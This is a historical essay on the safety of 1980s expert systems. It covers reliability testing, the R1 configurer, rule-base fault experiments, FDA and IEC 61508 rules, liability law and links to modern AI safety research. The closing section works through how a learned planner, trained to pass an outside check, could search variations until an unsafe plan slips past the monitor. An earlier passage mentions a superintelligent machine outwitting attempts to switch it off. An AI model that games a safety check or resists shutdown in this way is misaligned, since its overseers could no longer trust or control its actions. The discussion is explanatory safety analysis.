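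French and colleagues proposed a more demanding test. Its scripts would include at least one failure of every bus (a conductor that distributes power to several pieces of equipment). Testers would count the program's errors by severity, with a missed bus failure as the worst, and record how long the program had been running. A reliability model would then use the counts to estimate how often BLSS would fail.

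Rushby had described the most widely recommended model for conventional software. It assumes that people correct the program as failures come to light, so the failure rate falls as failures accumulate:

λ = λ₀(1 − m/v).

Here λ₀ is the failure rate at the start, m is the number of failures so far, and v is the number expected in total. In Rushby's example, a program starts with 10 failures per hour of computing and will have 100 altogether. After 50 failures, the rate is 10 × (1 − 50/100) = 5 per hour. The model also predicts how much more testing a program needs. After ten hours, this program would fail 3.68 times an hour. Reducing that rate to one failure in about 2,200 hours would take 37 more failures and 90 more hours.

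The method depends on somebody noticing the failures. If users recognise only half of an expert system's wrong answers, the recorded failure rate will be half the true one, and nobody will correct the mistakes they miss. Rushby thought it would be rash to assume that such models worked for AI software, because in 1988 there seemed to be no systematic failure data to test them against.

BLSS did not supply any either. When the consultants left, its developers had drafted requirements and a design but had not begun formal testing. They did not seem to be following the plan as well as the consultants had hoped. The other project was to assess prototypes for NASA's planned Space Station Freedom, first for usefulness and then for correctness. No prototype reached the second stage, mainly because the station's design had changed.

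French and colleagues called their results "moderately successful at best". Six to eight months had been too short, and neither project had an established process for officially adopting and enforcing the methods. The developers had training, expert help and, at first, considerable interest, but nobody required them to continue. This suggests that teaching developers the methods would not be enough to get them used. Two projects are too few to show that requiring the methods would have worked better, particularly as a redesign disrupted one of them.

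### Fifty orders for computers

The history of R1, the program that configured VAX computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, includes an acceptance test and what followed it. Customers could choose components individually, so most orders were different. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes how the program added or replaced parts until an order was complete and consistent, then drew diagrams of how the roughly 90 components fitted together.

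Rushby recounts the plan for testing R1. The program would configure 50 orders, and a panel of 12 experts would examine the results. The developers would correct any faults and repeat the test every three weeks with 50 new orders until R1 was accurate and reliable enough. In practice, they used only the ten most recent orders in each round. R1 went into routine use after five rounds, or 50 orders in total.

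A year later, an expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers were using its detailed layouts. When somebody eventually asked them, they gave valuable advice about which parts of the task mattered. McDermott wrote in 1981 that Digital's manufacturing organisation had used R1 regularly since January 1980. Both accounts can be true, so a report of regular use is weak evidence that people can rely on a program.

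Rushby thought the choice of test orders was naive. Many were trivial, and nobody had looked for difficult ones that R1 might get wrong. McDermott later admitted that at the end of the tests R1 was "still a very inexperienced configurer". The developers had also confused testing to improve the program with testing to decide whether to accept it. Since they corrected R1 between rounds, only the last ten orders tested the version that went into use. Panel members disagreed about how to configure some orders, and the people who would use the results were not involved enough in the tests.

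Chance in a small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 40 per cent of orders had needed changes from the start, R1 would have configured ten typical orders without a fault only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰), and with no more than two mistakes about one time in six. Ten consecutive orders should also have been fairly typical of the work, including its trivial part. The later reviewer may therefore have applied a different standard from the panel's, or the orders may have become harder. The experts had disagreed with each other, so some of the changes may have been matters of preference, and the 40 to 50 per cent is not necessarily R1's error rate.

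Digital's engineers continued to correct and extend R1, and it became dependable. Wrong configurations could also be corrected before or during assembly, so a poor acceptance test did limited damage. Gaschnig and colleagues, whose account of R1 Rushby followed, recommended a period of experimental use, a follow-up study and a revision before release. If a program that advises on drugs were released before these steps, its early mistakes would harm patients.

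### Faults in real and altered rule bases

In 1990 Rushby and Crow, also of SRI, examined an expert system that diagnosed faults in NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with gas jets that let an astronaut fly free of the shuttle. Preece and colleagues describe the expert system as simple, with about 100 rules. Rushby and Crow compared manual testing with a basic rule checker and found real faults in the program. If such a small program had faults, larger ones probably did too. Nobody knew how many faults the program had in total, so the study could not show what proportion either method found.

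Experimenters can avoid this problem by deliberately adding faults and counting how many are found by people or tools. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai of the University of Minnesota did this with a 41-rule system for manufacturing computer chips. Manual tests found the faults very effectively, and a simple consistency checker performed poorly. Preece and colleagues cautioned that the system was small enough for testers to try every case, and that the checker compared rules only in pairs.

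The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, paid for a larger experiment by SAIC, an engineering contractor. The experiment fills the fourth volume of SAIC's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, which the regulator published in 1995 as NUREG/CR-6316. SAIC recruited 20 people from three nuclear utilities, the regulator's training centre, a university and two contractors. They worked on real expert systems, ten on one that tracked emergency procedures for a boiling water reactor and ten on one that assessed the safety of a pressurised water reactor.

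SAIC trained the participants in four methods, which they used in turn over three days. In some methods, participants traced each requirement to the part of the knowledge base meant to satisfy it. In the others, they inspected the knowledge base directly for errors. Half of each group worked by hand, and the other half also received the results of automated checks. Those with the automated results found significantly more defects of every type, raised fewer false alarms and finished sooner. SAIC knew of no earlier behavioural experiment on any kind of verification or validation.

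This is better evidence than a builder's report that their own checker found faults, because the experiment included people without the tool. But the groups were small, with five people using the tool and five working without it for each system. The most effective tool was simulated and drew on additional engineering information about the two systems, so its success shows what a checker with such information might achieve, not what the tools on sale in 1995 could do. The result also supports Preece's view that ordinary checkers are limited because they lack knowledge of the world.

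Preece and colleagues tested whether different tools found the same faults in GIBUS, a system of 207 rules built for the European Space Agency to monitor satellite batteries. A battery that discharges too far can in extreme cases produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite. Different people made three faulty versions of GIBUS, each with about 25 plausible mistakes such as typing errors, wrong numbers and missing rules. The researchers then applied a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a testing tool. Each found faults that the others missed, so finding no faults with one tool gives only limited reassurance.

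Studies with planted faults can include only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. They were still useful, because few developers were using tools for finding faults, and Preece and colleagues thought the lack of evidence for the tools was one reason. Builders had little reason to adopt them without evidence, and evidence from working projects was hard to get while so few builders used them. This resembles the deadlock that Green and Keyes had described.

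### What the builders remembered

In 2018 pioneers of the expert systems industry met in California to record their memories. The transcript of one session, in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), covers the industry's decline. Denny Brown, who had worked at the company Teknowledge, regretted that the field never had a standards group. Database companies had a common language, SQL, while each expert system tool had its own way of representing knowledge.

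Brian McCune, another pioneer, replied that the 1980s had been too early for standards because they follow commercial success, and there had not been enough of it. Paul Harmon, who had written an industry newsletter, thought there had been little market for the tools. The historian David Grier looked up two relevant international standards from 1995, but neither McCune nor Doug Lenat, the founder of Cycorp, had heard of them.

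The pioneers regretted the lack of standards for languages and tools. Nobody in this exchange mentioned a standard for how thoroughly to test a program or how well it had to perform, so their regret is not evidence that builders at the time wanted safety standards. A common language might still have helped with safety, since one checker could then have examined rules from many companies.

They said more about maintenance. Edward Feigenbaum recalled that Digital spent $2.7 million a year, in 1987 dollars, maintaining R1 because the company's products kept changing. Burton Grad, one of the moderators, said that a knowledge base was probably out of date before it went into operation and that companies were unwilling to pay to keep it current. Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp, disagreed in one case: he thought owners would maintain systems that preserved a rare expert's knowledge.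 These recollections date from thirty years later and concern business, but an outdated rule base is also a safety problem.

### The accident record

The later surveys and experiments did not fill the gap in failure data that Rushby noticed in 1988. The 1991 survey collected developers' views of reliability, the BLSS project ended before anyone counted errors, and the nuclear experiment measured how well people found defects in rules. None was designed to record injuries, so they provide no accident rate, and the lack of accidents in them is not evidence that expert systems never hurt anyone.

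Even a proper register with very few accidents in it would be hard to interpret. The expected number of entries is roughly

n × d × (1 − c) × r,

where n is the number of times people consult the systems, d is the proportion of advice that would cause harm if followed, c is the proportion of that advice which somebody corrects in time, and r is the proportion of the resulting accidents that the register attributes to the system.

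Suppose physicians consult a program 10,000 times and 5 per cent of its advice is harmful. If they catch 95 per cent of the 500 mistakes, 25 patients come to harm. If one accident in ten reaches the register, it will have two or three entries. An unsupervised program whose advice is harmful only 0.25 per cent of the time would also harm 25 patients and produce the same number of entries. Someone reading the register could not tell the two programs apart, although removing the physicians from the first would raise the number of patients harmed from 25 to 500.

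The disappointing reliability in the 1991 survey and the faults that people found in real rule bases are some evidence that the systems were unsafe. A short list of accidents might still mean that they were safe, because a fault in a rule may never affect a decision, and a wrong answer may be harmless.

Limited use is another possibility, and some direct evidence supports it. Few of the NASA flight controllers' programs became certified applications. Feigenbaum said at the Computer History Museum meeting that his industry had sold mainly to research groups and hit "a giant wall" when it approached the people who ran corporate computing. If the most dangerous applications mostly stayed in the laboratory, they could rarely have hurt anyone.

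People may also have corrected the programs' mistakes. An expert changed many of R1's configurations, and BLSS left the flight controller to decide whether an anomaly mattered. *Expert systems and nuclear safety*, a paper for the American Nuclear Society, advises that validation tests should confirm that the person keeps control. Where builders followed this advice, a good record reflects the work of both the program and its user, so it does not support letting the program act alone. The experiment with pilots also showed that users do not always catch mistakes.

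Finally, accidents may have gone unrecorded. A hospital could record a wrong treatment as the physician's error without mentioning the program that had recommended it. Companies also kept their systems confidential. Even in 2018, some of the pioneers would not name clients or describe in detail projects they were proud of, and a company has more reason to hide a failure than a success. Feigenbaum also pointed out that rule-based methods survived inside ordinary business software, so an investigator who traced an accident to one of those rules might reasonably classify it as a software fault rather than an expert system failure.

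Limited use and human correction have the most direct support, but nobody can say how much each contributed without records of how often people consulted a system, what they changed and what happened next. Digital had part of this information for R1. The proportion of configurations that its expert changed became known a year after the program passed its tests.

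## Regulation, standards and legal liability

Regulators and standards bodies had no accident rate to guide them when they decided how to treat expert systems. Their rules show which failures they thought serious enough to guard against and whom they expected to catch those failures. But lobbying, professional habit and the wording of older laws also shape rules, so neither a strict rule nor an exemption proves how dangerous a technology was.

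### Competent human intervention

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and in the 1980s it had to decide whether to regulate programs that only give advice. It drafted a policy on computer products in September 1987 and revised the draft in 1989. Both versions exempted programs that physicians used with "competent human intervention", meaning that a qualified person would apply their own judgement before the output could affect a patient. A physician who read MYCIN's advice before writing a prescription would be intervening, but nobody would be if a drug pump set its own dose. The FDA never finalized the policy and withdrew it in 2005.

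The exemption treated an advisory program much like a textbook, whose advice physicians are also free to reject. It depended on a competent person being present, but the experiment with airline pilots showed that competent people do not always intervene when it matters.

Some expert systems counted as medical devices or as parts of them. FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998) briefly discusses what their makers should do. FDA wanted the knowledge base verified for accuracy and the rules analysed for "logical or common-sense contradictions". It also wanted the system to show the reasoning path behind every conclusion, so that the user could judge whether the path was sound and whether the program had failed to explore another valid one.

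Anomaly checkers could do part of this work. The last request was harder to satisfy because, as Bell had pointed out, a list of what a program used does not show what it left out.

The FDA was more worried about neural networks, which it said were difficult, "if not impossible", to qualify by traditional methods because their behaviour is determined by training rather than by a strict specification. It was also concerned about closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment automatically based on measurements of the patient. It called safety critical in these devices because the clinician no longer has direct control, and it asked makers to consider what would happen if several things failed at once.

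The FDA sorted software by "level of concern", which measured how severely a failure could injure someone. For software faults, it advised makers to assume that the failure would occur and to plan according to its severity. This is sensible when nobody can calculate a failure rate, but it means that a program's level of concern tells us little about the chance of an accident.

The guidance describes some real incidents involving ordinary software, but none in its discussion of expert systems. At least one radiation device used a default dose, without displaying it, if the operator forgot to enter one. A monitor attached to a newborn began to show half the true heart rate when the rate exceeded 240 beats a minute, and gave no alarm. The infant was short of oxygen and needed emergency treatment. The lack of expert system incidents could mean that there were few, but FDA also observed that people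 often attribute errors caused by software design to something else, because little physical evidence remains.

### From intervention to review

Congress put a similar exemption into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. Two law firms describe the conditions, in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). To qualify, in plain words, software must meet all four:

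- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to the professional.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

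The fourth condition requires more of the software than the drafts of the 1980s did. Those drafts could have exempted a program that printed only a dose, if a physician checked it. The Act also requires that the physician be able to see where the dose came from. This condition resembles FDA's 1998 request for a reasoning path, but the resemblance alone does not prove that Congress took the idea from FDA.

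MYCIN would probably have met all four conditions, since physicians typed in the findings and could ask to see the rules, but meeting them would not have improved its advice on cholera. The Act also refers to what the software is intended to do, so a company can meet the fourth condition without a trial showing that physicians actually find mistakes. The exemption does not cover programs for patients, who would usually find it harder to judge the medical reasoning. FDA says its existing policies still apply to those programs if they are devices.

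FDA published its interpretation of the conditions on 28 September 2022, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. Critics, including a senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added requirements that were not in the Act and were holding back useful software. FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 with a new version that is also non-binding.

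Lawyers disagreed about how much FDA had changed its guidance. Cooley called the updates incremental. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) thought the changes were more than minor and found it unusual that FDA had not asked for public comment first. FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

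Under one change, FDA will ease its enforcement of the device requirements for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The argument for this is good where only one treatment is appropriate, because any alternatives the program had to list would be worse. But a single complete suggestion also discouraged pilots from working out other routes on their first flight. The programs did not change between 5 and 7 January, so the revision shows that FDA's view of the burden of regulation had changed and is not evidence that the risk had fallen.

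### Integrity levels and artificial intelligence

Industrial engineers started instead with the accident they wanted to prevent. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) circulated a draft standard for safety-related software in 1989. This work eventually led to the software part of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), usually called IEC 61508. The standard applies to functions such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too high.

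Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how much they depend on it. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4. For a function that seldom has to act, each level sets a range for the chance that it fails when needed. The standard also grades design techniques for each level. The grades below come from a pre-publication text, IEC (1997):

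| | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing when needed | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Fault detection and diagnosis | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| "Safety bag" | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| AI fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
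| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

In IEC 61508, "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but engineers may still use it if they justify the choice, according to Lundteigen's university course text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*. Under the standard, they should record their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

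A companion guide, IEC (2000), describes AI fault correction as the use of AI to forecast faults, correct them and supervise the system while it runs. The rules might come directly from the system's specification, and engineers could check them against it. The guide calls this approach "very efficient", although the table to which it refers readers advises against it. One of the two references is a textbook on expert systems.

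The guide does not give the reason, but other entries suggest that the objection was mainly to automatic repair. Dynamic reconfiguration, which moves a program's functions to other hardware after a breakdown, has the same grades. Both techniques change a system while it is running, possibly into a state that nobody has tested. The guide also warns that safety systems should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to correct it, because only some errors can be corrected properly.

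The IEC was more favourable to the "safety bag", an independent computer that monitors the main one and ensures that its actions are safe, though not necessarily correct. This is similar to Rushby's proposal for a conventional program to check the loading plans from AALPS. The guide cites a conference paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety as its reference for the safety bag, so the IEC accepted AI at least as a source of ideas for monitoring.

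The guide also does not recommend unrestricted use of the programming language C at SIL 3 or 4. It highly recommends C at every level, however, if programmers keep to a restricted part of the language, follow a coding standard and use analysis tools. Programmers therefore had an agreed way to make a risky language acceptable, but the guide gives no equivalent for AI fault correction. The poor grade for AI fault correction is better evidence of a missing method of assurance than of accidents caused by AI.

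Engineers could also justify some software components by their record in use. The guide requires an unchanged specification, use in different applications, at least a year of service and no safety-related failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails less than once in 100 uses, it asks for 300 uses, which agrees with the 3/n rule for test cases. For one failure in 100,000 uses, it asks for 99.9 per cent confidence. Since e⁻⁶·⁹ is about 0.001, the number of uses is

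6.9 / 0.00001 = 690,000.

An expert system with no written specification could not meet the first requirement. If it had one, its owners would need to make a new case for trusting the system whenever they changed what it was supposed to do. Digital had used R1 extensively, but the company's products kept changing.

IEC (2010) replaced the first edition. An engineer's blog, Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the advice against AI above SIL 1 remained, and interprets it as applying to AI in general. The original entry is about using AI to correct faults in safety software, so it does not obviously apply to a program that suggests causes of a fault to a plant operator. But if engineers commonly read the entry as the blog does, it would have discouraged more uses of AI than its wording covers.

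### When to refuse the work

Some safety engineers gave stricter advice than the IEC. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, reports an email debate among them in the autumn of 2000. They advised an engineer whose customer wanted AI in a safety-critical system to redesign the system without it. If the customer refused, the engineer should isolate the AI behind conventional components that could prevent a dangerous action. If isolation was impossible, the engineer should withdraw from the project.

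Peter Ladkin, one of the participants, thought that engineers could cite their professional codes if the customer then sued them for breach of contract. He read the British Computer Society's code as giving engineers a positive duty to tell a customer when something was beyond the state of the art. Whitby's 1989 code had also put duties on the builders of AI, and by Ladkin's argument a code might protect a builder who refuses.

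Harper also found an assumption about human control inside a numerical safety target for airliners. The reasoning behind the target begins with about one fatal accident per million flying hours. Failures of aircraft systems cause roughly a tenth of these accidents, and an aircraft has perhaps 100 possible system failures that could cause one. The allowed rate for each is therefore

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour.

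The remaining nine-tenths of the accidents come from causes such as human error and bad weather. The calculation leaves them out on the assumption that pilots deal with the aircraft's surroundings and the machinery only carries out their commands. A program that took over the pilots' decisions could also make some of their errors. It could meet the target for mechanical and electronic failures and still fly the aircraft into a storm. Harper doubted that anyone could justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours for such decisions, because even a reasonable action can end badly in extreme enough conditions.

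### Safety depends on the use

In 1997 *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published a special issue on safety. Robertson, its guest editor, held that whether a knowledge-based system creates a safety problem depends on the context in which people use it, and that this context should also limit the choice of design and determine how the builders argue that the system is safe. Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

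The safety case an expert system needs depends on how the system is used, so it cannot be determined by inspecting the rules alone. If a mechanic uses a program to diagnose faults in pumps and tests the suspected part before replacing it, the safety case can rely largely on those tests. If the same program, with the same rules, shuts pumps down by itself, its builders need evidence that it will not stop a pump that is cooling a reactor.

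The papers in the issue dealt with different parts of such arguments:

- Sharkey and Sharkey considered what statistical evidence could support a neural network when a proof was impractical, especially for inputs unlike those in its training.
- Gurr studied how to present a design to engineers from different backgrounds, because even a correct formal argument may not persuade people who can't follow it.
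- Price and colleagues added models of how equipment behaves to failure modes and effects analysis, an established method in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow.
- Krause and colleagues surveyed ways for programs to help people construct safety arguments.

Robertson thought knowledge engineers' methods were often at least as rigorous as those of conventional programmers. He attributed the difficulty to people using these methods on parts of problems that nobody fully understood. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it does not make their results safer. A builder who chooses a poorly understood problem needs stronger evidence of safety than one who automates a well-understood calculation.

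IEC 61508 also takes account of context, because the integrity level depends on the safety function. Robertson's approach gives more weight to the people around the system, who can change while the program stays the same. If a hospital cuts its staff and nobody has time to check a program's advice, the original safety case no longer applies. Somebody has to notice this, and the program's developer may find out later than everyone else.

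Newer documents distinguish more carefully between uses of AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, includes an annex on how IEC 61508 applies. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an identical edition, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second arrangement is much like the safety bag and the isolation that Harper described. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information and methods but imposes no requirements, and it does not by itself withdraw the old advice against AI fault correction.

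The National Academies also point to ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles. It addresses hazards that arise when a system works as intended but encounters a situation beyond its abilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. McCarthy's cholera example illustrated much the same danger in 1984.

### Three kinds of defect

Hyman, Johnston and Spar (1988), in *Knowledge Based and Expert Systems*, thought it inevitable that people would sue over defective expert systems as sales grew. They advised developers to look for hazards early and change the design where necessary. They also wanted developers and buyers to define their responsibilities before a dispute arose.

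Hyman, Johnston and Spar wrote in *Legal liability and system safety applied to expert systems* (1989) that contracts would raise questions about specifications, acceptance tests and later maintenance. The 1991 survey and the history of R1 showed that expert system projects were often weak in these areas. Many builders had never written the documents that a court would have looked for.

The main legal uncertainty was whether advice from a program was a product or a service. Under strict liability in the United States, a company that sells a dangerously defective product is generally liable for the injuries it causes, even if the company took every possible care. A person who provides a service, such as a physician or consultant, is usually liable only for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Expert systems were sold in boxes, like products, but people bought them for the kind of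 advice a consultant gives.

American courts had already considered liability for faulty information in print. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, so strict liability did not apply. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. The court also remarked, though not as part of its ruling, that software that failed to do what its designers intended might be a product. A lawyer could have cited the case for either side of a dispute over an expert system, which resembles the encyclopedia in its content and a chart in the way people use it.

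### One wrong dose

Suppose a pharmacologist supplies a rule that sets the dose of a drug for patients with weak kidneys at 100 mg, when the safe dose is 10 mg. A company puts the rule into an expert system and sells the system to a hospital. A physician accepts the recommended dose, and the patient is seriously injured.

If the program is a product, the patient can sue the company without proving that anyone was careless. Hyman and colleagues listed three kinds of defect, and small changes to the story produce each of them:

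- A design defect exists if the company built the program as it intended, but the intended rule was dangerous. The story as told fits best here. The lack of a check on the maximum dose might be another design defect.
- A manufacturing defect exists if the product departs from its own design. This might apply if the pharmacologist wrote 10 and a typist entered 100, although every copy would then contain the mistake, which makes it look more like a fault of design.
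- A marketing defect exists if the company failed to give a necessary warning. The rule might be right for adults, for example, and the company might not have told hospitals that it was unsafe for children.

If the program provides a service, the patient has to prove that somebody was negligent. The two approaches put different questions to each party:

| | Strict liability for a product | Negligence |
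|---|---|---|
| Company | Was the program defective, and did the defect cause the injury? | Would a careful company have found the wrong rule? |
| Pharmacologist | Probably not liable, because the pharmacologist supplied knowledge and did not sell the program | Was the pharmacologist careless, and did they owe a duty to patients they never met? |
| Physician | Not liable on this ground, because physicians provide a service | Would a competent physician have noticed a dose ten times too high? |

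Under either approach, the company could argue that the physician made the decision. The patient could reply that the company sold the program for physicians to use, and should have expected some of them to follow mistaken advice. A court would have to decide whether the physician's decision reduced or removed the company's responsibility.

Under negligence law, nobody might have to pay damages. The pharmacologist might have made an honest mistake, the company might have tested the program as thoroughly as its competitors tested theirs, and the physician might have had good reason to trust it after hundreds of correct answers. The general lack of testing could have protected the company, since a court may compare it with the rest of the industry. But courts can also find that a whole industry has been careless. After the US nuclear regulator published SAIC's guidelines in 1995, it would have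 been harder to argue that no testing methods were available.

Strict liability would give the patient a better chance of compensation and put the cost on the company, which can correct the rule in every hospital at once. The company could try to recover the money from the pharmacologist if their contract allowed it. However, the company might have to pay for a mistake it could not reasonably have found, and might therefore decide not to sell a program that would have helped many other patients.

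Displaying the program's reasoning weakens the physician's legal position, because if the screen showed the rule and its dose, the company could say that the physician had everything needed to spot the error. Under the Cures Act, the same feature helps exempt software from FDA regulation. The rules can therefore leave much of the responsibility with the physician, which is hard to defend unless physicians usually catch such errors.

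The number of lawsuits would not measure how often expert systems cause harm. A patient who never learns that a program recommended the dose has no reason to sue its maker, and a company may settle a claim privately. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability has since resolved part of the argument about products by treating software as one. It excludes mere information, however, so there may still be disputes over whether an error counts as a faulty program or bad information.

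### Old expert systems under a new law

The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, needed a definition of AI that covered programs that learn from data but not all software. Its definition depends on whether a system infers, from its input, how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to the Act's explanatory text, the definition includes systems that infer from knowledge people have encoded, as well as systems that learn. The definition excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules people have defined.

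MYCIN shows why this boundary is difficult to draw. People wrote all of its rules, but its inference engine combined them to reach conclusions that nobody had written down for the particular patient. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI within the definition. A program that only raises an alarm when a temperature passes 40 degrees would normally fall outside it. Many programs with a few dozen rules fall between these two cases, including the fault-finders that British companies built in the 1980s.

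The definition determines only whether the Act can apply. Most of a system's obligations depend on its use, so a program that diagnoses patients may face strict requirements while a similar program that diagnoses faults in office printers faces few or none. A fixed list of rules that falls outside the definition can also be dangerous, because a wrong dose is just as harmful when it comes from a simple table.

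## Comparison with later concerns about advanced AI

The European Union's AI Act covers both expert systems like MYCIN and systems that learn from data under one definition, but researchers have mostly studied the safety of the two separately. Many current concerns about AI resemble those of Michie, McCarthy or Rushby. Later researchers may have drawn on the earlier work, or they may have met similar problems and reached the same kinds of conclusions independently. Reference lists are useful but imperfect evidence of which happened, because an author can absorb an idea from a colleague without knowing its source, or cite a predecessor discovered only after finishing the work.

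### Who cited whom

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed a research programme on accidents in machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error. Its 170 references include Weld and Etzioni's paper on Asimov's First Law but nothing by Rushby, Fox, Michie or Boden. One sentence near the end describes Weld and Etzioni as earlier researchers who wanted a formal version of the law and dealt mainly with classical planning. The next sentence credits informal essays by two of the paper's own authors with inspiring parts of it. The paper thus recognised Weld and Etzioni as predecessors but did not name them as a source of its ideas.

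Both papers address how to keep a system from causing damage while it pursues a goal. Weld and Etzioni's planner protected the conditions its user had listed. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish faster, and wanted to prevent such damage without anyone having to list every object in the room. One simple idea is to penalise the robot for the distance between the room's current and initial states, written d(sᵢ, s₀).

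Suppose a robot loses one point for each object out of place. It loses a point for breaking a vase, as intended. But it also loses a point if somebody moves a chair while it is working, and it can avoid the penalty by putting the chair back. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The chair would have been moved anyway, so the robot loses no point for it. But standing still can also cause harm, for example if the robot stops while carrying a heavy box.

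Weld and Etzioni avoided the problem with the chair by assuming that only the planner changed the world. The 2016 proposal drops that assumption and replaces the list of hazards with a measure of change, but somebody still has to choose the measure. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as constant or always changing, depending on how the designer describes it.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) provides less complete evidence. The notes on pages 301 to 311, which cover the second chapter to the start of the fifth, do not mention Rushby, Fox, Michie, Boden, or Weld and Etzioni. They do cite McCarthy's 1958 proposal for a program that reasons from stored knowledge, and they trace the fear of machines to an 1847 article. These notes concern AI's history, prospects and misuse. Russell sets out his proposals for controlling AI in later chapters, so the notes are weak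 evidence of what influenced those proposals.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) revived the idea that people might be unable to control a superintelligent machine, which is older than MYCIN. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, traces the idea to Alan Turing's warning of 1951 and to the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Turing imagined that people might control such machines by turning off the power. The objection that a superintelligent machine would outwit anyone who tried this had appeared in print by 1970. Wilks thinks science fiction also encouraged the idea's revival. This history does not rule out other influences on Bostrom's book.

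The *ai risk bibliography draft*, a 2012 list on the forum LessWrong, covers more of this literature. Its entries from 1982 to 1997 are by Good, Minsky, Moravec, Crevier, Vinge, Hanson and Bostrom. Michie appears only as co-editor of the 1982 volume that contained Good's paper "Ethical machines". So at least one critic of expert systems had contact with the people who wrote about superintelligence, although nothing in the list suggests that its compilers were interested in his own warnings.

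Safety engineering provides a clearer line of influence. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, who wrote the 1986 survey of software safety, to present-day AI. Researchers who propose safety cases for AI also borrow from industries that used them much earlier. Rushby and Fox drew on the same engineering, so some of the resemblance between their work and later work on AI safety probably comes from this common source rather than direct influence.

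### Minimum competency and safety cases

Rushby's minimum competency requirement closely resembles two current approaches, "guaranteed safe" AI and safety cases. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI combine a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof or calculated bound that the system will stay within them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about using safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general models, "nascent".

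*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how people construct safety cases and looks for reusable patterns of claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim, for example, that a model will not give a novice useful help in making a poison. The evidence might be results from tests with novices, and the developer would have to argue that those tests represent what novices would do after release.

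Rushby's idea carries over best where an outside check can detect the danger. His balance check for AALPS's loading plans would work equally well on plans from a learned model, and nobody would have to understand the model to use it.

The proof about grocery bags is much harder to transfer because it examined one rule at a time, and a learned model has a huge set of numbers, adjusted together in training, instead of such rules. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged an impressive effort to verify an aircraft collision avoidance system, but wrote that formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning. A developer can partly avoid this difficulty by proving something about each proposed action rather than about the model, but only if somebody can specify which actions are safe. An equation makes this possible for an aircraft's balance, but nobody has a similar equation for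 harmful advice.

Learning also creates a problem for outside checks. Suppose a check wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000, and that one plan in 100 is unsafe. If the planner's mistakes have nothing to do with the check, an unsafe plan gets through once in 100,000 plans. Now suppose that training has rewarded the planner for plans that pass, and that it tries variations on an unsafe plan until one does. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k variations passes is

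1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ.

For 1,000 variations, this is about 63 per cent. The check is as accurate as before, but the planner is now searching for the check's errors. Rushby's planner did not learn from whether its plans passed, so he had no reason to treat it as an opponent.

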